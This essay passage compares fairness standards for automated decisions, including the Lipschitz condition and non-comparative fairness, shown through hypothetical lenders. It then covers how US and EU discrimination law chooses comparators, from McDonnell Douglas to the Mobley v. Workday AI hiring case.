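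Under one proposal, every fairness standard must involve comparisons, so a rule that decides about only one person can't be unfair. An individual standard must also have bounded evidence, meaning that for some fixed number k, whenever a rule is unfair, some set of at most k people proves it. The proof must hold whoever else is in the population and however the rule treats them, as long as its treatment of the people in the set doesn't change.

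For the Lipschitz condition, k is 2. One middle scorer from A with a 25% chance of a loan and one from B with a 70% chance are enough to show that Lender 2 violates it, no matter how many fairly treated applicants are added.

Statistical parity has no such number. Lender 1 approves 74% of A and 26% of B. Suppose 300 high scorers joined B's original 100 members and the lender approved 90% of them, as it does with high scorers in A. It would then approve 296 of B's 400 members, which is 74%. The violation would disappear even though the lender treated every original applicant the same as before, so no set of those applicants could prove a violation that would remain whoever else applied. Equalized odds fails the test for similar reasons.

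Proving a violation of other individual standards may require comparing more than two people. Ben-David and colleagues suggest a convexity requirement, under which a rule that approves several people should also approve anyone whose characteristics lie between theirs. With d characteristics, d + 2 people are always enough to prove a violation. For credit score alone that means three people, such as a high scorer and a low scorer who get loans and a middle scorer who doesn't. Applied to chances of approval, the requirement rules out the lender that approves 90% of high and low scorers but only 50% of middle scorers, even though that lender satisfies both statistical parity and the Lipschitz condition.

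Bounded evidence is less useful if the auditor can see only final decisions. Lender 1 gives every middle scorer a 50% chance of approval, so half of all pairs of middle scorers will contain one approval and one refusal. Those different outcomes don't show that the two applicants had unequal chances. An auditor who can read the chances from the model needs to compare only two people, but one who sees only decisions has to compare approval rates among many similar applicants, much as a group metric does.

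### Who was mistreated?

Ben-David and colleagues also want an individual standard to identify who was wronged. A violation of the Lipschitz condition shows only that two people were treated too differently, but adding an order of preference over outcomes solves this. If everyone would rather have a loan than not, the mistreated person in the Lender 2 pair is the middle scorer from A.

Knowing who was mistreated doesn't determine the remedy. Suppose a lender approves one of 40 similar applicants and refuses the other 39. A count of mistreated people would include all 39, but the lender can remove the unfairness by changing one decision and refusing the successful applicant too. Ben-David and colleagues point out that this hurts that applicant and helps nobody.

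They then use their evidence to measure harm to groups. One score is the share of each group that has a valid complaint against somebody. Without an order of preference, a violation involving one person from each group would count equally against both, so the score couldn't show which group was worse off.

With the usual distances, Lender 2's scores are 40% for A and 60% for B. A's 40 middle scorers can complain about B's middle scorers, who have a chance 45 points higher. B's 60 low scorers can also complain about B's middle scorers, whose chance is 50 points higher when the metric allows only 40. By these scores, the lender seems to mistreat B more, even though the gaps behind A's complaints exceed the metric's limit by much more and B's complaints are all about other members of B. If the auditor counted only complaints about the other group, the scores would be 40% for A and zero for B.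 If the metric allowed 50 points between neighboring bands, B's score would also be zero.

Unlike an ordinary group metric, this measure ties each complaint to specific people. A member of B can use a specific comparison to show that the lender should have approved their application, which they couldn't do with a 48-point gap alone. The disadvantage is that people without a comparable counterpart count toward the size of their group but seldom have grounds for complaint. Lender 1, for example, scores zero for both groups despite refusing 90% of B's low scorers.

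### Fairness without comparison

Philosophers call it non-comparative injustice when someone is denied what they are due, regardless of how others are treated. For example, a bank that refuses every applicant satisfies the Lipschitz condition and every group metric that compares approval rates, but an applicant with an excellent record could still object. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) observe in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* that nearly all fairness metrics are comparative and therefore miss such cases.

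Telukunta and Nadendla (2021), in *Non-Comparative Fairness for Human-Auditing and Its Relation to Traditional Fairness Notions*, propose a metric that doesn't miss them. An auditor decides what each person x ought to receive, f(x), and the system's actual decision is g(x). The system is fair, up to a tolerance ε, if

d(g(x), f(x)) < ε for every x

Here d measures the distance between two decisions. An auditor can apply this test to people who have no comparable counterpart. If the auditor thinks high scorers deserve a 90% chance of a loan, Lender 2 wrongs A's high scorers by giving them a 50% chance, whether or not B has any high scorers.

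The test also matters for individual fairness. If the auditor's decisions about two similar people differ by less than δ, the system's decisions differ by less than δ + 2ε, because each can be up to ε away from the auditor's. If the tolerance is 5 points and the auditor treats middle scorers identically, the system's decisions about any two of them can differ by at most 10 points. Telukunta and Nadendla prove similar results for several group metrics, under an extra assumption about how smoothly the relevant probabilities change.

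They also say that the converse holds for individual fairness, but they prove only that a system close to an unfair auditor will be unfair too. They don't prove that an individually fair system must agree with a fair auditor, and the bank that refuses everyone is a counterexample.

The result therefore depends on the auditor. In their experiments, Telukunta and Nadendla used simple rules they wrote themselves in place of human auditors. For the Adult data, the rule predicted a high income for anyone with at least a bachelor's degree. For COMPAS, one rule predicted reoffending for defendants with a felony charge and one to three earlier offenses, but not for those with the same charge and more than three. They treated this rule as fair by statistical parity because it came within 5 percentage points of parity by both race and sex, but few people would accept it as a statement of what each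 defendant deserves.

Ben-David and colleagues would call this approach a test of correctness rather than fairness, since it never compares two people. The label may not matter much to someone whose application was wrongly refused. The more serious problem is that the auditor's task is harder than choosing a similarity metric. Two experts can agree that middle scorers in groups A and B deserve the same chance of a loan but disagree on whether that chance should be 25% or 70%.

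## How does discrimination law choose whom to compare?

Most discrimination claims are comparative, so courts rarely have to decide what each applicant deserves. Someone who loses a job or is refused a loan has to show that other people were treated better, or would have been, and a judge has to decide which people are similar enough to compare.

American discrimination law has two main types of claim. In a disparate treatment claim, a person argues that an employer or lender treated them worse because of a protected trait, and often points to a similarly situated person outside the group who did better. In a disparate impact claim, the claimant shows that a neutral-looking rule harms a protected group more than others, usually by comparing group rates, and doesn't have to prove intent. Potomac Law's *Disparate Impact Under Fire* notes that an employer can defend such a rule as a business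 necessity. According to Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*, the Supreme Court first recognized disparate impact claims in *Griggs*, the case about high school diplomas. Congress added them to Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination, in 1991.

Lender 2 would face a disparate treatment claim from applicants in A with middle scores. Lender 1 never uses the group label, so applicants in B would have to bring a disparate impact claim over its unequal approval rates. The lender could reply that credit scores predict repayment.

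### Finding a comparator

*McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973) set out the usual way to prove disparate treatment when the employer doesn't admit to it. Percy Green, a Black mechanic whom an aircraft maker had laid off, took part in an illegal protest that blocked roads to its plant, and the company then refused to rehire him. The Supreme Court held that a rejected applicant can begin by showing that they belong to a racial minority, that they applied and were qualified, and that the employer turned them down and kept looking. The employer then has to give a reason for the rejection. Green could challenge the reason by showing that the company had kept or rehired white workers whose misconduct was of "comparable seriousness".

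Courts disagree about how similar a comparator must be. In *Lewis v. Union City*, a Georgia police department dismissed Jacqueline Lewis, a Black detective with a heart condition, after her doctor advised against the Taser shock required in training. She pointed to two white officers who had failed fitness tests and were given 90 days to improve. In 2019 the full Eleventh Circuit appeals court ruled that comparators must be similarly situated "in all material respects", and that the two officers were not. Later that year, a panel of the same court allowed her case to proceed on other evidence. A claimant without a counterpart can still win, though it is usually harder.

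### The qualified pool

In disparate impact cases, and in disparate treatment cases about an employer's general practice, the parties often argue about which population to use for comparison. *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977) concerned a district near St. Louis where 22 of 1,231 teachers (1.8%) were Black. The trial judge compared the teachers with the district's pupils, about 2% of whom were Black, and saw no problem. The Supreme Court said the right comparison was with qualified teachers in the relevant labor market.

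That left the question of where the market ended. In the two school years after Title VII began to cover public employers, Hazelwood hired 405 teachers, of whom 15 were Black. If a share p of the qualified teachers is Black and the district hires n people without regard to race, then

expected Black hires = np

standard deviation = √(np(1 − p))

| Labor market | Black share of teachers | Expected Black hires | Shortfall in standard deviations |
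|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis County and the city | 15.4% | 62 | 6.5 |
| The county without the city | 5.7% | 23 | 1.7 |

The Court regarded gaps of more than two or three standard deviations as suspicious, so the verdict could depend on whether the comparison included teachers in the city. The city's own school district was trying to keep its staff half Black and may have attracted teachers who would otherwise have applied to Hazelwood. The Court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide.

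A qualified pool resembles conditional parity, with qualification as the legitimate factor, but it can include people without counterparts because qualification usually sets only a minimum. If a court decided that a middle credit score was good enough for a loan, it would leave out B's low scorers but keep A's high scorers. Lender 1 would again show the 24-point gap that results from merging the top two bands.

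*Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) applied the same principle to salmon canneries in Alaska. Filipino and Alaska Native workers did most of the unskilled work on the canning lines, while mostly white employees held better-paid jobs, such as accountant, electrician and boat captain. An appeals court thought the racial contrast between the two workforces was enough to begin a disparate impact case. The Supreme Court disagreed, 5–4, because the people on the canning lines were not the pool of qualified candidates for the skilled jobs.

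Suppose half of the cannery workers were nonwhite, but only 10% of the region's qualified accountants were. A company with 10% nonwhite accountants would fall 40 percentage points short under the appeals court's comparison, but would not fall short under the Supreme Court's. The Supreme Court's comparison is better evidence about how the company chose its accountants, but it doesn't measure the separation that Justice John Paul Stevens, in dissent, likened to a plantation economy. The majority added that the result would be different if the companies had deterred nonwhite people from applying. In 1991 Congress reversed other parts of the ruling, about who has to prove what, but left the qualified-pool comparison unchanged.

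Sometimes even the applicant pool is too narrow a comparison group. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), Alabama required prison guards to be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds. Together the requirements ruled out about 41% of American women and under 1% of men. The Supreme Court accepted these national figures instead of data on actual applicants because people who knew they were too short or too light might never have applied.

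### Accurate averages and balanced totals

*Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978) concerned an accurate generalization. The department's female employees would live about five years longer than its male employees on average, and so draw their pensions for longer. The department therefore made women contribute 14.84% more than men on the same salary.

The Supreme Court held that requiring women to contribute more than men violated Title VII, which protects individuals. Many women die younger than the average man, and these women had paid more without any extra benefit. The department objected that equal contributions would make men subsidize women. The Court replied that insurance always makes better risks subsidize worse ones, as when healthy people share a plan with sick people. It also rejected the suggestion that equal contributions would have an unlawful disparate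 impact on men.

*Manhart* poses a problem for correcting a similarity metric by group, because such corrections can also rely on generalizations that are wrong about many individuals, as when Binns's college corrects SAT scores by a group average. The Supreme Court later allowed some voluntary affirmative action under Title VII, so *Manhart* doesn't forbid every use of group membership. But in 1991 Congress banned employers from adjusting employment test scores or using different cutoffs by race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

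In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the state required welfare workers to pass a written exam before it would consider them for promotion to supervisor. The final promotion totals favored the plaintiffs' group.

| | Took the exam | Passed | Promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black candidates | 48 | 26 (54%) | 11 (23%) |
| White candidates | 259 | 206 (80%) | 35 (14%) |

The state more than offset the exam's effect at the next stage, promoting 42% of the Black candidates who passed and 17% of the white ones. Four Black employees who had failed the exam sued. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that a balanced "bottom line" was no defense, because promoting some Black candidates did not help those excluded by an exam that might be irrelevant to the job. Justice Lewis Powell argued in dissent that disparate impact is a theory about groups, so if claimants can use group statistics to prove discrimination,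 employers should be able to use them to disprove it.

Powell had a point about consistency, because the four employees relied on pass rates for everyone who took the exam and didn't have to show that they would have made good supervisors. But the majority's rule prevents the kind of cancellation that lets Lender 2 reach parity.

### Comparable situations in EU law

European Union law makes a similar distinction. Under the 2000 directive on racial equality, direct discrimination occurs when one person is treated less favorably on racial or ethnic grounds than another "is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation". The words "would be" allow a hypothetical comparator, so a claimant doesn't have to find a real person who was treated better. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule would put people of one racial or ethnic origin at a "particular disadvantage",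 unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. A second directive from the same year uses nearly identical definitions for religion, disability, age and sexual orientation at work.

The EU's Court of Justice doesn't always require a comparator. In *Dekker* (1990), a Dutch training center refused to hire a woman because she was pregnant. All the other applicants were women, so there was no man to compare her with. The court held that this didn't matter, because only women can be refused a job for being pregnant. By contrast, in *General Electric v. Gilbert* (1976), the US Supreme Court compared pregnant women with everyone else, including other women, and found no sex discrimination in a disability plan that excluded pregnancy. Congress overturned that result two years later.

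Whether a court finds a difference in treatment can depend on whom it considers comparable. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had mounted meters six to seven meters above the ground in a mainly Roma district, where residents couldn't read them, and at about 1.7 meters elsewhere. The company said it did this because of tampering. The Court of Justice held that all of the company's customers in the town were in a comparable situation, whichever district they lived in. If the court had compared only customers in the same district, it would have found no difference in meter height, just as matching on zip code would hide discrimination by the bank that lends by zip code.

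In *Test-Achats* (2011), the court reached much the same result as *Manhart*. EU governments had argued that men and women were not comparable for insurance because their risks differed. The court replied that comparability depends on the law's purpose, which here was to remove sex from insurance pricing. It struck down an exception that had let insurers keep setting prices by sex.

Indirect discrimination cases usually compare group rates, so the size of the gap matters. *Seymour-Smith* (1999) concerned a British rule that workers needed two years in a job before they could claim unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition. The court thought this 8.5-point gap didn't look large enough by itself to show indirect discrimination, though a smaller gap that persisted for years might.

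### American policy since 2025

In the United States, the federal government has largely stopped supporting disparate impact claims. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible", according to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) explains that the order directs all agencies to give enforcement low priority and to review pending investigations, lawsuits and settlements that depend on the theory. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of civil rights groups, argues in *Trump's Executive Order* that the order fundamentally misunderstands the law.

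The Department of Justice (2025) then removed disparate impact liability from its Title VI rules, effective December 10, 2025, and the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) did the same in June 2026. Title VI covers discrimination by race, color and national origin in programs that receive federal money (Hartz, Henthorne and colleagues, 2025, *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI*). These changes matter because the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals can't sue to enforce such regulations, so nobody else can bring a disparate impact claim under Title VI if the agencies won't act.

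Employment is different because Title VII itself provides for disparate impact claims, and only Congress can change a statute. Workers can still sue, even if the government won't sue on their behalf. Mondaq's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate Impact Liability Under Title VI* adds that unequal group rates remain useful as evidence of intentional discrimination and that state and local laws still apply. But the executive order directs the attorney general to examine whether federal law overrides state laws of this kind.

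Some states and cities have gone the other way. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defense to discrimination claims. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. This metric compares whole groups and ignores qualifications. If it applied to loans, Lender 1 would score 26 ÷ 74 = 0.35 for group B, and Lender 2 would score a perfect 1.

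### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched American case about AI hiring tools involves several of these disputes. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports his claim that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's tools and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims go ahead. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles job discrimination, backed Mobley at that stage and cited guidance on AI that it later deleted.

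Mobley then asked to notify other applicants aged 40 and over so that they could join the age claim. The law allows such a collective action only for people who are "similarly situated". Workday argued in its brief that these applicants were not, because they had applied for different jobs with different employers and requirements. It added that all four people who had already joined Mobley admitted that they lacked the minimum qualifications for some of the jobs they had sought. The company wrote that evidence about whether an electrician was qualified for a customer service job would be worthless for deciding whether a lawyer was qualified for a software job.

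The company relied on an earlier age discrimination case against Google. In 2016, the same federal court had refused to approve a group of all applicants over 40 regardless of qualifications. It did approve a narrower group of people whom Google had interviewed in person for certain engineering jobs. In its 2018 decision in the case, *Heath v. Google LLC*, the court found substantial evidence that these people were similarly situated and kept the group together.

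Lin sided with Mobley on May 16, 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) explains that the Google case concerned disparate treatment, which requires claimants to show that they were qualified. Disparate impact claims don't require this. A claimant has to identify a specific practice and show that it caused a significant disparity. Mobley challenged Workday's AI recommendation system, and whether that system disadvantages older people is the same question for everyone it scored, sorted, ranked or screened. The injury Mobley alleged was having to compete on unequal terms, which unqualified applicants can suffer too, although qualifications may matter later for damages.

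Both sides used "similarly situated" in an unusual sense. Everyone in the proposed group is over 40, so the question was whether the claimants were enough like one another to share a lawsuit. Lin didn't decide which younger applicants they should be compared with. Workday warned that mixing qualified and unqualified people would make a disparity hard to prove statistically. Lin accepted that it might, but said the whole group shared this problem, so it was no reason to split the group up.

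She also accepted, at least for now, that claimants could combine results across employers. She cited a sex discrimination case in which Costco wanted to test each region separately, but the court preferred nationwide figures, partly because the company's promotion practices came from top management. Combined results can mislead, however, as they did in the Berkeley admissions data. If older people apply more often to employers that reject nearly everyone, their overall success rate will be lower even if the software treats every age alike. An expert would need to compare applicants for similar jobs to rule this out.

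The ruling was preliminary and required only plausible allegations. Since then, Lin has mostly ruled against Workday:

- On March 6, 2026, she held that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. HR Dive (2026) notes that two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held the opposite.
- On June 22 she let claims under California law go ahead, along with a claim that the software penalizes signs of disability such as gaps in employment. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not added it properly.
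- In July she refused to allow an immediate appeal of the March ruling, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The same case log records a setback for the plaintiffs in June, when a judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's own bias-testing data.

In September the plaintiffs asked to bring class actions covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked Judge Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of these people, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data contain no ages. If that is right, nobody has yet shown the court a comparison of older and younger applicants.

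Workday also says the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is a kind of matching, since it compares the same people with and without the software. But people who join a lawsuit over rejections will mostly describe rejections, and the two groups of employers may have offered different jobs. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

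### Comparability without a metric

A similarity metric gives two people one distance for a given task, but whether they are legally comparable depends on the claim. Workday's electrician and lawyer may be similarly situated for deciding whether its software disadvantages older people, yet neither could serve as the other's comparator in a disparate treatment case. Legal comparability is also closer to a yes-or-no question than to a distance. If two workers are not similarly situated, an American court has no rule for how much worse an employer may treat one of them, whereas the Lipschitz condition sets a limit for every pair.

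The metric is stricter than discrimination law in another way. Lender 2's 50-point gap between middle and low scorers in B violates the Lipschitz condition, but a low scorer could not sue for discrimination, because both applicants belong to the same protected group and the lender separates them by credit score. Similarly, an employer that chose between equally good candidates on a whim would violate the condition but not discrimination law, as long as the whim was unrelated to a protected trait.

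The law also allows reasons that nobody wrote down in advance. An employer can respond to a comparison by explaining how the other person differed, and the claimant can try to show that the explanation is false. A public metric would fix which differences count before anyone applied, whereas in court the two sides argue about this afterward, as they did in the Harvard admissions dispute.
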